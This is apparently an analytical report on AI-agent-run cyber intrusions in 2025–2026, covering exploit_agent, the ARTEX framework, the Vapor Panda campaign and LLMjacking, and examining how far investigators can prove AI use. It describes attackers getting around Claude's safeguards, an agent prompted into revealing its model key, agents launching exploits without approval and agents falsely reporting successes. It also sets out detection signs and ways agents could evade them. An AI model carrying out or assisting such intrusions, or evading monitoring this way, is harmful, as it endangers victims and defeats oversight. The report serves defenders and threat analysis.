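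Google's evidence covers the steps from a new patch to the launch of an exploit. The server also had scripts for later stages of an attack, such as exploring a network, guessing passwords, installing web shells and removing those left by rival attackers. Google describes what these scripts could do but doesn't describe an agent deciding when to use them, so as far as anyone has shown, the automated part of the operation ends at the attempt to get in.

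The server held data stolen from real victims, and Google's analysis suggests that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google doesn't give the number of victims or establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent led to any of the thefts. The operator could have guessed a password with one of the other scripts or broken in manually.

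A Russian label in a configuration file marks the keys for the AI models as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The word "pilot" is a further reason for caution, because the operator may have been trying the system out. Another comment is an instruction to enter the keys "here, not in the chat", which sounds like advice from a coding assistant. If so, a model may have helped build the framework as well as run it.

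Model-written exploits also often fail. Hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online after the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October. exploit_agent could attack continuously and rarely get in, but that might satisfy an operator who pays little for each attempt.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, made a stronger claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. She called this the first example Google had found of attackers automating discovery, exploit writing and exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". She may have meant that the attackers gained access, or only that they were trying to. Google could settle the question by publishing a record of one exploit, from the patch it was based on to the data it helped steal. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in the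 same article, was more careful, describing a system set up to go from a fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

The November report includes evidence from elsewhere that defenders have less time to patch. In late August, attackers exploited two linked flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) reports that researchers used AI to make working exploits within a day. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, the monitoring company GreyNoise found that an attacker, probably using an AI model, targeted hundreds of organisations four days after the flaws became known.

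Google also reports that disclosed vulnerabilities and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. AI may have contributed to these increases, but the totals include flaws and exploits that people found without it.

### Whether November reversed September

In September, GTIG had not seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". Ten weeks later, in November, it reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The November finding overturns the September statement only if discovery and exploitation are enough of an attack to count as a pipeline.

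If a pipeline only has to run from finding a flaw to launching an exploit, Google did reverse its position, and it had good reason to, because it had found a new server. NTN24 notes that the September report described only early efforts, such as partly automated scanning and exploitation. The September statement still holds if a pipeline must also steal data, because Google hasn't shown that exploit_agent did that without help.

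The November report supports the longer definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes passages in which GTIG expects attackers' operations to keep "approaching fully agentic intrusions". The article says Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in three to six months. OKDIARIO gives one to three months for attacks with almost no human involvement, perhaps because it describes an easier milestone. Neither forecast would make much sense if Google thought such attacks had already arrived, although the title of its blog post suggests that they have.

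The cases also differ in where Google got its evidence and how far the AI went:

| Case | Source of the evidence | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese group's attack framework | Gemini use | Helped with the design | Tried to build it, with no known attack |
| Six-hour campaign | Mandiant investigation | Helped build the framework, then scanned, collected credentials and fixed errors | Broke into the cloud systems and gave the instructions |
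| Recon | Exposed attacker server | Had instructions for researching flaws | Unclear beyond running the server |
| exploit_agent | Exposed attacker server | Analysed patches, wrote exploits and launched them | Set up the system; role after entry unknown |

Google found the most autonomous system on an attacker's server, not in its model logs or in a breach investigation. "Not yet observed" therefore described only what Google had come across by September, and exploit_agent may already have been running then.

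Several groups also used ready-made agent frameworks such as ARTEX during intrusions that autumn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders guidance on these frameworks in October.

### Theft of victims' AI access

Responders can detect AI abuse much more easily when attackers use the victim's own account. In LLMjacking, attackers steal access to a company's AI models and leave the company to pay. Mandiant handled several such cases in 2026. According to Help Net Security, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some of them and reached $1 million in the worst case. In one case, attackers used leaked credentials and a network of hijacked computers to make millions of requests to a model in about 24 hours.

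The attackers get in by familiar methods. Some find keys in public code repositories, and others buy them from groups such as UNC6780. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that UNC6780 spreads credential-stealing malware through software packages and sells the AI logins it collects. One attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that companies use to manage access to several models, and turned a restricted key into full administrator access.

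At METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, an attacker found an exposed dashboard for an agent and prompted the agent to reveal the key to its model. The attacker used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits used would have been worth about $600,000.

Criminals resell stolen access through shops that GTIG calls "LLM mixers". Prices range from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use. Biometric Update reports that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, which suggests that demand was growing faster than supply.

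A victim's bill and usage records can show that someone stole AI access, when and at what cost, but they may not show what it was used for. Someone who bought the stolen access could be planning an intrusion, writing an essay or running a business on cheap credits, and Mandiant can't tell which unless the victim kept the prompts. An attack on an AI account, known as LLMjacking, is therefore not proof that anyone used AI to carry out an attack.

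The trade also makes AI providers' records harder to interpret. A mixer spreads its customers' requests over a pool of stolen accounts, so one attacker's work can appear under the names of several innocent companies. The provider still has the prompts, but banning an account would cut off the victim, and the attacker could switch to another stolen account.

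## Intrusions run by AI agents in 2026 and how investigators found them

Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server readable from the internet. CrowdStrike found four other agent-run operations through similar mistakes by attackers, and described them in a report of 21 October 2026. By then, attackers were also using a free agent framework called ARTEX in intrusions, and Microsoft, Mandiant and the FBI published warnings about it over the following weeks.

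### Four campaigns from May to August

All four attackers had left their agent frameworks in open folders, and all of them used Claude and got around its safeguards. Mynavi News and kv.by together describe the division of labour as follows:

| Attacker | What the agents decided | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English speaker | A "supervisor" agent chose each step from a plan, and an "executor" carried it out | Wrote the plan and built the pair of agents | Stole credentials, and medical records from at least one healthcare organisation in Argentina |
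| Probable Chinese speaker | Nearly everything in one system; in another, how to divide tasks among specialised agents | Built both systems and set more than 20 targets | Broke into government bodies in two countries |
| Low-skilled attacker in Indonesia | How to break in, with the help of 819 ready-made instruction files | Collected the files and prodded the model when it stalled | Broke into several Indonesian government domains and some companies |
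| Russian-speaking group | Which methods to use within a seven-stage workflow | Wrote the workflow and started it with one command | Stole corporate customers' data from a US maker of customer-management software |

Mynavi News reports that the attacker broke into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, while kv.by reports only that the attacker targeted them. As few as one of the organisations may have lost medical records.

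Neither account describes stolen data in the second and third campaigns. The term "government domain" is also vague, since it could refer to a ministry's mail system or a small agency's neglected website.

The Argentine supervisor had less freedom than the Russian-speaking group's agent, because it could choose only from steps that a person had written down.

According to Geller, two of the attackers used sophisticated harnesses and two used simple ones, and the simple ones were enough to break into many organisations. CrowdStrike concludes that the main obstacle to running such a large-scale campaign is the token budget, not the engineering. It expects that within a year unskilled attackers could run campaigns as large as those of organised criminals or state-linked groups.

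The Indonesian case is good evidence that a beginner can succeed with an agent. It doesn't show how often beginners succeed, because CrowdStrike has no count of those who tried and failed. Exposed files tend to reveal careless attackers, so beginners may be overrepresented among the four.

Anthropic should have records of all four campaigns, although the probable Chinese speaker's proxy service may have hidden who was behind the requests. Anthropic's September report covers the same months, but nobody seems to have publicly matched its cases to CrowdStrike's. A match would let investigators compare the attacker's files with Anthropic's logs of the same intrusion.

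### ARTEX

Each of those four attackers assembled a system of their own. ARTEX made that unnecessary. A Chinese security engineer released it on GitHub in late July 2026 as a tool for penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) passes on Microsoft's description of how it works:

1. The operator defines which systems to attack.
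2. A model breaks the job into objectives that the software can check.
3. Planner agents decide how to pursue each objective, and worker agents carry out the tasks.
4. A reporter agent writes up what the others achieved and how to repeat it.

The agents also share a record of what they learn, so a password that one agent finds is available to the rest. ARTEX has no built-in model, so the operator connects it to an outside one, which can be American or Chinese.

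ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, and has denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Others had already made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), which cites the monitoring company Datadog. The Chinese security company ThreatBook says one of its engineers wrote ARTEX as a personal project. The company now sells a commercial edition. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

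### The South Korean banks

CrowdStrike published its first ARTEX case, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), on 7 October. It describes a campaign from late September to early October in which an unknown attacker stole data from several financial firms.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that investigators linked the attacks to a single internet address. The server there ran ARTEX and had an open folder containing instructions for Claude Code. Those instructions mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held the attacker's conversations with Claude Code and the settings for ARTEX.

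The attacker used ARTEX mainly to find flaws and break into particular services, and a DeepSeek model did most of this work. The attacker got into one bank through a service that brokers used to check on loan applications, and into another through a system that supported employees' mobile work. The attacker also asked Claude for help finding Korean groups on Telegram that trade in stolen data.

Unlike GTG-1002, this case has outside confirmation. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. South Korea's financial regulator warned consumers the day before CrowdStrike published. The banks' statements confirm that someone stole the data, which the attacker's own servers can't confirm by themselves, but the evidence that an agent helped comes from those servers.

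Fu (2026) reports in *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse* that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a 26-year-old in China. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told Fu that the attacker's questions about where to sell the data showed that the attacker was a complete beginner, who could not have carried out such an attack five years ago. The questions do suggest someone new to selling stolen data, but they are weaker evidence of poor technical skill, because an experienced security tester turning to crime would need to ask the same thing.

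### Vapor Panda: more than 200 targets, nine confirmed cases of further activity

Vapor Panda is a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike has followed since 2021. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. For 11 days from 17 October, one ARTEX controller (the server that coordinates the agents) directed attacks in at least 14 countries. Targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

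CrowdStrike gave several figures for the campaign, and they measure different things:

- **More than 200 organisations** were targets.
- **About 140** of these had either a confirmed compromise or evidence of one that CrowdStrike accepts with moderate confidence.
- **Nine** had confirmed post-exploitation activity, meaning that the attackers did something further after getting in. At these organisations they installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY.
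- **At least 12 others** faced password spraying, in which attackers try a few likely passwords on many accounts.

The figure of nine comes from CrowdStrike's written report, and the figure of 140 comes from remarks to the news site CyberScoop. The Vanguard USA (2026) relays those remarks without saying how many of the 140 are confirmed. Its later article, *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), says the group used ARTEX "to breach about 140 targets" and omits the moderate confidence.

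Both 140 and nine could be wrong as counts of successful break-ins. Some of the evidence for the 140 may come from transcripts of the agents' work, which CrowdStrike recovered because the controller was intermittently exposed. Agents sometimes report successes that didn't happen, as Claude did in GTG-1002, so 140 may be too high. Nine is probably too low, because investigators usually need records from the victim to confirm what attackers did after getting in, and CrowdStrike may have had those for only some of the 200.

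At a pharmaceutical company, the operator also told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. If the attackers then worked mainly on those machines, CrowdStrike would have recorded less of the intrusion than it normally does.

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists some victims by type, including two Latin American foreign ministries and an interior ministry in the Middle East, and notes that CrowdStrike cites no confirmation from a government or a victim. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Korean reporters in November that some attacks on Korean diplomatic and foreign-policy organisations had succeeded, but he didn't name the organisations.

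### The human instructions in the transcripts

In the recovered transcripts, the software labelled the operator's messages "human instruction" in Chinese, so investigators can separate a person's decisions from the agents' without inferring them from the pace of the commands. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) adds that these messages carried timestamps in Chinese time.

The operator told the agents to write web shells, extract administrators' passwords and list which computers had security software. Between these instructions, the agents chose their own routes, pursued several at once and switched when one failed. CrowdStrike, quoted in National Law Review, believes this lets one operator try more techniques against more targets than they could by hand.

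Human operators sometimes supplied data as well as instructions. Help Net Security quotes CrowdStrike's description of an attack on a Greek government body in which the agent did the technical work but depended on old material, including a file exported from the organisation's mail server in 2022. The operator supplied this file, and the agent used the keys in it, which the organisation had probably never changed, to read people's mail. The operator also had a key for the organisation's remote-access system and said it came from a 2024 leak.

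AI agents ran Vapor Panda's intrusions, but not fully autonomously, because the operator stepped in at decision points. The transcripts are much better evidence of the degree of autonomy than the percentage Anthropic gave for GTG-1002, because they show the operator's interventions. A count of the instructions at each victim would make the comparison more exact, but CrowdStrike hasn't published one.

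The planning agents in one intrusion took in about 1.4 billion tokens. Stolen AI access resells for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, so that many would cost between $140 and $35,000. The group may have paid less by running models on its own machines, as Korea JoongAng Daily notes. An intelligence service could afford even $35,000 to break into a foreign ministry. A criminal attacking hundreds of small companies would need to pay closer to $140 for each, which fits CrowdStrike's view that the token budget is the main constraint.

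### Storm-0940 and the speed of agents

Microsoft attributed the October compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup to Storm-0940, a separate Chinese state-aligned group. IT service companies use ConnectWise's products to manage their customers' systems, so one break-in can give attackers access to many organisations.

Microsoft says Storm-0940 tried to sign in to more than 2,250 downstream tenants (individual organisations' separate areas within a cloud service). The Vanguard USA, summarising the FBI alert, says the compromise "gave access to" more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft's wording, which describes attempted logins rather than break-ins, is safer to rely on because the company can see the logins.

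Microsoft also sees different evidence from a response firm because it runs the login service for all of these organisations. Each one might have noticed some failed logins and ignored them, but Microsoft can recognise the attempts as one campaign.

Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one round of the group's password spraying produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. That rate is weak evidence of AI use, since a script could match it.

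A better indication is how quickly Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access, which in several cases took less than three hours. That time includes examining the target, finding a weakness and deciding how to use it, so it depends on much more than typing speed. Microsoft doesn't say how long the group took before it had ARTEX, so it isn't possible to tell how much time the agents saved.

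Kaspersky's investigation of attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America comes closer to a comparison, because the attackers worked both ways on the same network. They used another open-source framework, CyberStrikeAI. After breaking in by hand, they spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the agent's implant, Help Net Security reports, events followed this course:

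- Within two minutes, the agent had secured its access to the machine and examined it.
- It spent about five hours mapping the network.
- A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour.

These periods add up to about six hours, yet the attackers took three to four days to gain control of the network's administrator accounts. The agent presumably spent the rest of that time waiting for a person. The attackers' server also restarted mostly during business hours. A fast agent can still be part of an operation run by people working office hours, so a victim who measured only the total time would see a fairly ordinary intrusion.

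### Mandiant, the FBI and Unit 42

Mandiant has encountered ARTEX in its response cases since late August, a month after the framework's release, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX's users included criminals who extort money. Mandiant and Google Threat Intelligence Group published guidance for defenders on 30 October.

Rohit Nambiar, one of its eight authors, described Vapor Panda's campaign as a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. Meyers calls the group sophisticated. They may be judging different things, since an experienced espionage group can choose a noisy, ready-made tool to attack 200 organisations quickly. Nambiar also said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involvement. Google announced exploit_agent about two weeks later.

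The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that a range of attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other fields. It warned that the software lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once.

Much of this FBI alert repeats other investigators' findings. Its figure of three hours to privileged access matches Microsoft's, and the South Korean thefts were already public. Its count of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels came from the security company Censys and measures how widely people had installed the software. Some of them may have been security testers or merely curious, and the count would miss attackers who hid their control panels properly.

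According to the alert, Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX servers controlled by attackers, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated, partly because they are capable and cheap. American AI providers have no record of what an agent does through DeepSeek. If attackers are moving from Claude to DeepSeek, the ban reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will cover a smaller share of agent-run intrusions, and the public will depend more on incident responders and attackers' mistakes to learn about them.

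*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 24 November 2026) reports Unit 42's findings on campaigns it followed in which attackers used AI agents to automate intrusions across several platforms. The agents relied on standard tools but left distinct traces of how they worked. Dekel and Fakterman call the agents "autonomous", but people may still have directed the intrusions.

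None of the AI cases in Unit 42's February report, which covered investigations up to September 2025, involved an agent breaking in on its own.

The day after Unit 42's report, Microsoft named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into American telephone companies, and two North Korean groups. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups* reports that the European Commission shut down two staff applications after an attack with ARTEX, and that unidentified attackers who "apparently" used it stole data from three US intelligence agencies, including the CIA. There is still little evidence that ARTEX was used against the US agencies, and the article gives the wrong year for the software's release.

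### The traces agents leave

In the cases from autumn 2026, how quickly an intruder corrected a mistake was a better sign of an AI agent than overall speed, clumsy commands or telltale names. Those can also point to an agent, but each has an innocent or ordinary explanation.

Google's analysts saw ARTEX try to run a script and receive an error saying that it was too large. Within seconds, Fu reports, the agent had shortened the script and tried again. An ordinary program would have failed the same way every time unless its author had foreseen that error. A person could have shortened the script, but probably not in seconds. **An intruder that reads an unexpected error and fixes the cause almost at once is probably using a model.**

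Investigators need detailed records to see an agent correct its own mistakes. In the pump manufacturer example, suppose the agent reaches the clerk's laptop, its first script fails, and it writes a corrected one. If endpoint detection software recorded both scripts and their times, a responder could compare them and notice the correction. If the company kept only login records, the responder would see the clerk's account connecting to the file server, which would not look unusual.

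Agents also tend to be noisy. By default, ARTEX does nothing to conceal its activity. It sends bursts of varied requests, retries rapidly and jumps from one stage of an attack to the next, all of which stands out in logs. In one sequence, Google counted 27 events in 23 seconds. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote on 24 November that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find.

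That habit makes decoys useful. If the pump manufacturer created an administrator account that no employee used, a careful human intruder might suspect a trap and leave it alone, while an agent working through every account would probably try it. Amazon runs decoy systems on the internet for this purpose, and they recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The largest campaign they captured stole keys for AI models and used them to pay for the agents' search for more keys. Amazon learned this from its decoys, without needing evidence from a victim, a provider's logs or an exposed server.

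Responders can recognise agents more easily now than in 2025, partly because so many attackers use the same software. When every attacker had a home-made system, studying one taught a responder little about the next. ARTEX's default file names and behaviour recur from case to case, and CrowdStrike and others have published what to look for. Exposed servers also help, because an investigator who has both an agent's transcript and the victim's logs from the same attack can see how each of the agent's decisions appeared to the victim and search for the same pattern elsewhere.

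Intrusions run by AI agents may become harder to detect. Microsoft has seen attackers change the internet addresses and other details that simple filters check, and the monitoring company Infrawatch has found more than 130 variants of ARTEX. The National Cyber Security Centre expects that later frameworks may be designed with more attention to stealth. An agent could look much more like a person if it waited a few minutes between commands, though it would lose some of its speed.

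Evidence that an agent was used also doesn't establish that there was an attack. ARTEX is a penetration-testing tool, so a company that hires testers may find the same traces in its logs. Unlike Vapor Panda's labelled instructions, the traces can't show how much a person was directing the agent.

### From 45 attacks to 126

The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that CrowdStrike observed about 45 "agentic adversary attacks" in September 2026 and nearly three times as many, 126, in October as of late that month.

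CrowdStrike doesn't seem to have published a definition of an agentic attack, so it isn't clear what the company counted. It can't have counted every target, because Vapor Panda alone had more than 200 in October. If it counted intrusions at separate organisations, a single operator could account for 21 of the 81 additional attacks, made up of nine organisations with confirmed activity and 12 that faced password spraying. If it counted campaigns, 126 in a month would be far more striking, since each could have many victims.

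Better detection could produce the same rise even if attackers did nothing differently. Suppose 150 agent-run attacks reached CrowdStrike's customers each month. If analysts recognised 30% of them in September and 84% in October, their count would rise from 45 to 126.

An improvement that large is possible, but it is probably not the whole explanation. CrowdStrike published its first ARTEX case on 7 October, after studying the attacker's files and settings, so its analysts had much more information to work with in October than in September. On 30 October, the company announced on its website that it was further expanding threat hunting to cover AI, which could also raise the count for November.

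CrowdStrike has also changed how it counts attacks. SiliconANGLE reports that earlier editions of CrowdStrike's yearly threat-hunting report included only intrusions in which a person was typing commands, and that the 2026 edition adds automated ones. The company says this gives a more accurate picture, but readers can't compare the new totals with the old ones to see whether AI has increased the number of intrusions.

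Much of the rise was probably real. ARTEX wasn't public before late July, so attacks with it must have grown from nothing. Mandiant, Microsoft and Amazon, which have different customers and methods, all encountered it between late August and early November. Infrawatch found that the number of ARTEX servers rose sharply in early November, and that count doesn't depend on responders recognising an agent in a victim's logs.

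These observations support growth but not a tripling in one month. CrowdStrike could estimate the growth more precisely by applying October's detection methods to the data it stored in September. If the September count stayed near 45, most of the increase would be due to attackers' activity, but if it rose to 100, most would be due to improved detection.

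## Whether the two pictures conflict

Mandiant and Sophos made claims about 2025 as a whole. Kutscher wrote that it was not a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and Sophos wrote that the difference many people had expected AI to make "just didn't happen". Anthropic claimed that Claude had done much of the work in two campaigns that year.

These claims are compatible, because a few agent-run intrusions would be enough to make Anthropic right but would hardly change what responders see among tens of thousands of breaches a year. Verizon counted more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in the 12 months to October 2025. Suppose they included four successful break-ins by GTG-1002, and a response firm investigated 661 of the 22,000 at random. Even investigators who could always recognise an AI agent would have an 89% chance of seeing none of the four. If the 22,000 also included breaches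 at all 17 organisations in the GTG-2002 extortion campaign, the chance of seeing none of the 21 would still be 53%. Verizon did not count every breach in the world, so the real chance of missing them was higher.

The two sides do disagree about what GTG-1002 represents. Anthropic suggested that it probably reflected how attackers were using the most advanced models in general. In July 2026, Sophos called it "anomalous, rather than illustrative of a trend". Anthropic's statistics support Sophos's view for the period up to March 2026. Guru and colleagues found that banned users were much less likely to have Claude make decisions inside a victim's network than to ask for help preparing an attack. Anthropic's largest sample therefore looks more like the responders' reports than like GTG-1002.

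### Ten sources side by side

| Source | Who enters the sample | Period | Unit counted | What it can prove | Strongest AI claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, in Kutscher | Victims of targeted attacks | January to December 2025 | Investigations | What happened on victims' systems | Malware used a victim's own AI tools to search for files |
| Sophos, yearly report | Mostly smaller organisations, many with MDR | November 2024 to October 2025 | 661 cases | What happened on victims' systems | One verified deepfake |
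| Unit 42, yearly report | Victims of all sizes | October 2024 to September 2025 | More than 750 cases | What happened on victims' systems and in ransom negotiations | Attackers now use AI routinely |
| CrowdStrike, yearly report | Customers attacked by groups it tracks | 2025 | Attacks by "AI-enabled" groups | Activity on monitored computers | These attacks rose 89% |
| Verizon | Incidents from almost 100 contributors | November 2024 to October 2025 | Incidents and breaches | How many breaches began | AI mainly automates known techniques |
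| Guru and colleagues | Banned Claude users with detailed records | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 accounts | What users asked and what Claude did | Share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% |
| Anthropic, case reports | Notable misuse of Claude | 2025 to August 2026 | Campaigns | What Claude did, and part of what happened to victims | Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002 |
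| OpenAI, case reports | Selected misuse of its models | From February 2024 | Networks of accounts | What users asked and what the model replied | AI speeds up old methods |
| Google, threat reports | Gemini users, Mandiant's clients and exposed servers | 2025 to November 2026 | Selected cases | Depends on the case | An agent wrote and launched exploits without approval |
| CrowdStrike, exposed servers | Attackers who left files readable | May to October 2026 | Campaigns | Operators' instructions and agents' commands | One group used agents against more than 200 organisations |

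The periods these reports cover overlap less than their publication dates suggest. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, about two weeks before the end of Unit 42's sample and six weeks before the end of Sophos's. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report begin in December 2025, after both samples had closed, so comparing that report with the responders' yearly reports mostly means comparing different years.

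The units can't be converted into each other either. Vapor Panda's attacks with ARTEX could count as one campaign in an intelligence report and as anywhere from nine to more than 200 cases for response firms. They might not appear in Anthropic's data, because the group used DeepSeek and a second model that CrowdStrike didn't name.

Response firms also see only part of what attackers do. Google's analysts started tracking 83 campaigns in 2025, as well as others from earlier years, and Kutscher reports that Mandiant had investigated incidents in 35 of them. A group could have used an agent throughout one of the other campaigns without it appearing in Mandiant's casework. Responders rarely hear about failed attacks, and they can't count undiscovered intrusions.

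### What zero proven cases can rule out

If the deepfake video falls outside Sophos's 661 cases, the firm proved use of generative AI in none of them. If the true rate of proven use were 0.45%, or three in 661, a random sample of 661 cases would contain none about 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.45%. If the deepfake was one of the 661, the limit rises to about 0.72%.

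That is a limit on proven use. To get a limit on actual use, divide it by the share of AI uses that investigators can prove:

| Assumed share of AI uses that investigators can prove | Highest actual use that fits zero proven cases | Equivalent in 661 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9% | 6 |
| 10% | 4.5% | 30 |
| 1% | 45% | 300 |
| 0.45% or less | 100% | 661 |

Suppose attackers used AI in 300 of the cases and investigators had a 1% chance of proving it each time. They would expect to prove three uses, but they would have about a 5% chance of proving none. If the chance of proving each use were 50%, they would expect to prove about 150, so Sophos could then rule out 300 uses.

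The shares in the first column are assumptions. No response firm seems to have published its own. A firm could measure its share by having its red team attack a test network many times, with and without AI, and giving the records to investigators who don't know which attacks used AI.

The calculation also treats the 661 cases as a random sample, which they aren't. Most came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, while GTG-1002 targeted large technology companies, banks and governments. Sophos also dropped cases it couldn't clarify, which might have included an intrusion that looked strange because an AI agent ran it. The limits therefore apply at best to the sort of case Sophos kept.

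### AI-written emails and AI agents

The chance of proving AI use depends heavily on what the attacker used it for. For a phishing email, Sophos calls proof nearly impossible, so the last row of the table may be the right one. Attackers could have used a model to write every phishing email in the dataset and Sophos might still have proved none of them. **The absence of proven cases is almost no evidence about how often attackers used AI to write emails.**

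An agent-run intrusion gives investigators more evidence. An agent may issue hundreds of commands, correct its mistakes within seconds, and sometimes leave files behind. But to prove that an agent was involved, investigators need records of the commands, have to recognise the pattern, and have to meet Sophos's standard of "verified and incontrovertible" evidence.

Suppose, again with invented rates, that in 2025 the records survived in half of agent-run cases, investigators recognised the pattern in a fifth of those, and the evidence was strong enough in a fifth of the ones they recognised. They would then prove 2% of agent-run intrusions, and zero proven cases would be compatible with agents running up to 23% of all cases. By late 2026, with records still surviving in half of agent-run cases, the same firm might recognise four in five of those and prove half of the ones it recognised. It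 would then prove 20% of agent-run intrusions, and zero proven cases would limit agents to about 2.3% of all cases. How much a count of zero rules out therefore depends heavily on whether responders knew what to look for.

There is good reason to doubt that they did in 2025. Anthropic published its account of the GTG-2002 extortion case in August 2025, about a month before the end of the period Unit 42 covered and about two months before the end of Sophos's. CrowdStrike and Google published lists of ARTEX's traces more than a year later. Unit 42's investigators did notice possible signs of AI in their 2025 cases, such as heavily commented scripts and uniform replies from extortionists. But those are signs of AI writing, and an investigator looking for them could easily miss an agent that ran ordinary commands.

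Andy Piazza of Unit 42 explains that those commands look ordinary because the techniques that work against a computer depend on that computer's technology, not the attacker's. An agent stealing passwords from a Windows server has to do much the same things as a person would. Kutscher found attackers using command lines and scripts in 45.9% of Mandiant's cases, more than any other technique, and an agent would use them too.

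The lack of agents in Sophos's cases is therefore moderate evidence that agent-run intrusions were rare among its customers in 2025. The evidence is stronger when combined with Anthropic's study, which had a much better chance of finding agents and still found only 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement. The two sources have different weaknesses, but both suggest that few attackers had AI models working inside victims' networks.

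Response firms could improve the evidence by rechecking their stored records. Very fast corrections of unexpected errors could be a useful sign to look for, at least for victims whose detailed command records survive. ARTEX's file names wouldn't help with cases from 2025, because the software didn't exist yet.

### Why responders don't count every suspicion

Responders could report more AI use if they accepted weaker evidence, but many of the extra reports would be wrong. Sophos makes a similar point about automated threat detection, citing Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy. When real attacks are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

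Suppose agents ran 1% of the 661 cases, or about seven, and a firm flagged every intrusion with unusually fast commands. Suppose also that this test caught 80% of the agent-run intrusions but also flagged 5% of those that people ran with ordinary scripts. The firm would flag about five agent-run cases and 33 others, so about one flag in seven would be correct. If it published all 38 as AI attacks, its figure would be nearly six times the true number.

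A strict standard such as Sophos's gives a count that is too low, but the cases it includes are probably real. A loose standard can give a count that is too high or too low, and readers can't tell which. A firm could avoid choosing between the two standards by reporting proven and suspected uses separately.

### What AI providers miss

Each provider has logs only for its own service. Sophos mentions an attacker who used both Claude Code and GPT to generate scripts for attacking Mexican government organisations, so Anthropic and OpenAI would each have had part of the logs. Neither would have had any logs of LAMEHUG, the Russian malware that requested its commands from a Chinese model through Hugging Face.

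If attackers run a model on their own hardware, no outside company has the prompts. Nobody knows how common this is. Sophos cites Recorded Future's finding of no confirmed cases of malware that carried its own model and ran it on a victim's computer. Attackers can more easily set up a model on their own servers, so that finding is little evidence of how often they do. Google found that exploit_agent's operator had connected it to some local models.

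Gaps in a provider's data can be hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found relatively few requests for help with attacks on Active Directory or with Kerberos, the system that Windows networks use to check identities. These attacks are common in real intrusions, and Sophos found that attackers typically tried to reach Active Directory within hours of getting in. Perhaps the banned users never got that far, or already had tools that worked. They may also have used another company's model for that part, which Anthropic couldn't see in its own logs.

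Providers also have little evidence of what happened to victims. In the pump manufacturer example, Anthropic might have a complete record of how Claude wrote the fake invoice email but not know whether the clerk opened it. Even a large number of such records wouldn't establish that any company had lost data.

Neither side can therefore calculate the share of breaches that involved AI, because providers don't know how many breaches there were and responders often don't know whether AI was used. They could make a better estimate by privately matching their cases and applying a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose providers knew of 40 agent-run intrusions, responders had recognised 30, and six were on both lists. Responders would then have found 15% of the providers' cases. If they found the same share of all agent-run intrusions, the total would be about 200.

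The estimate would probably be too low, because providers warn victims who then call responders, so the same intrusions are likely to end up on both lists. It would still be better than anything providers and responders can publish separately.

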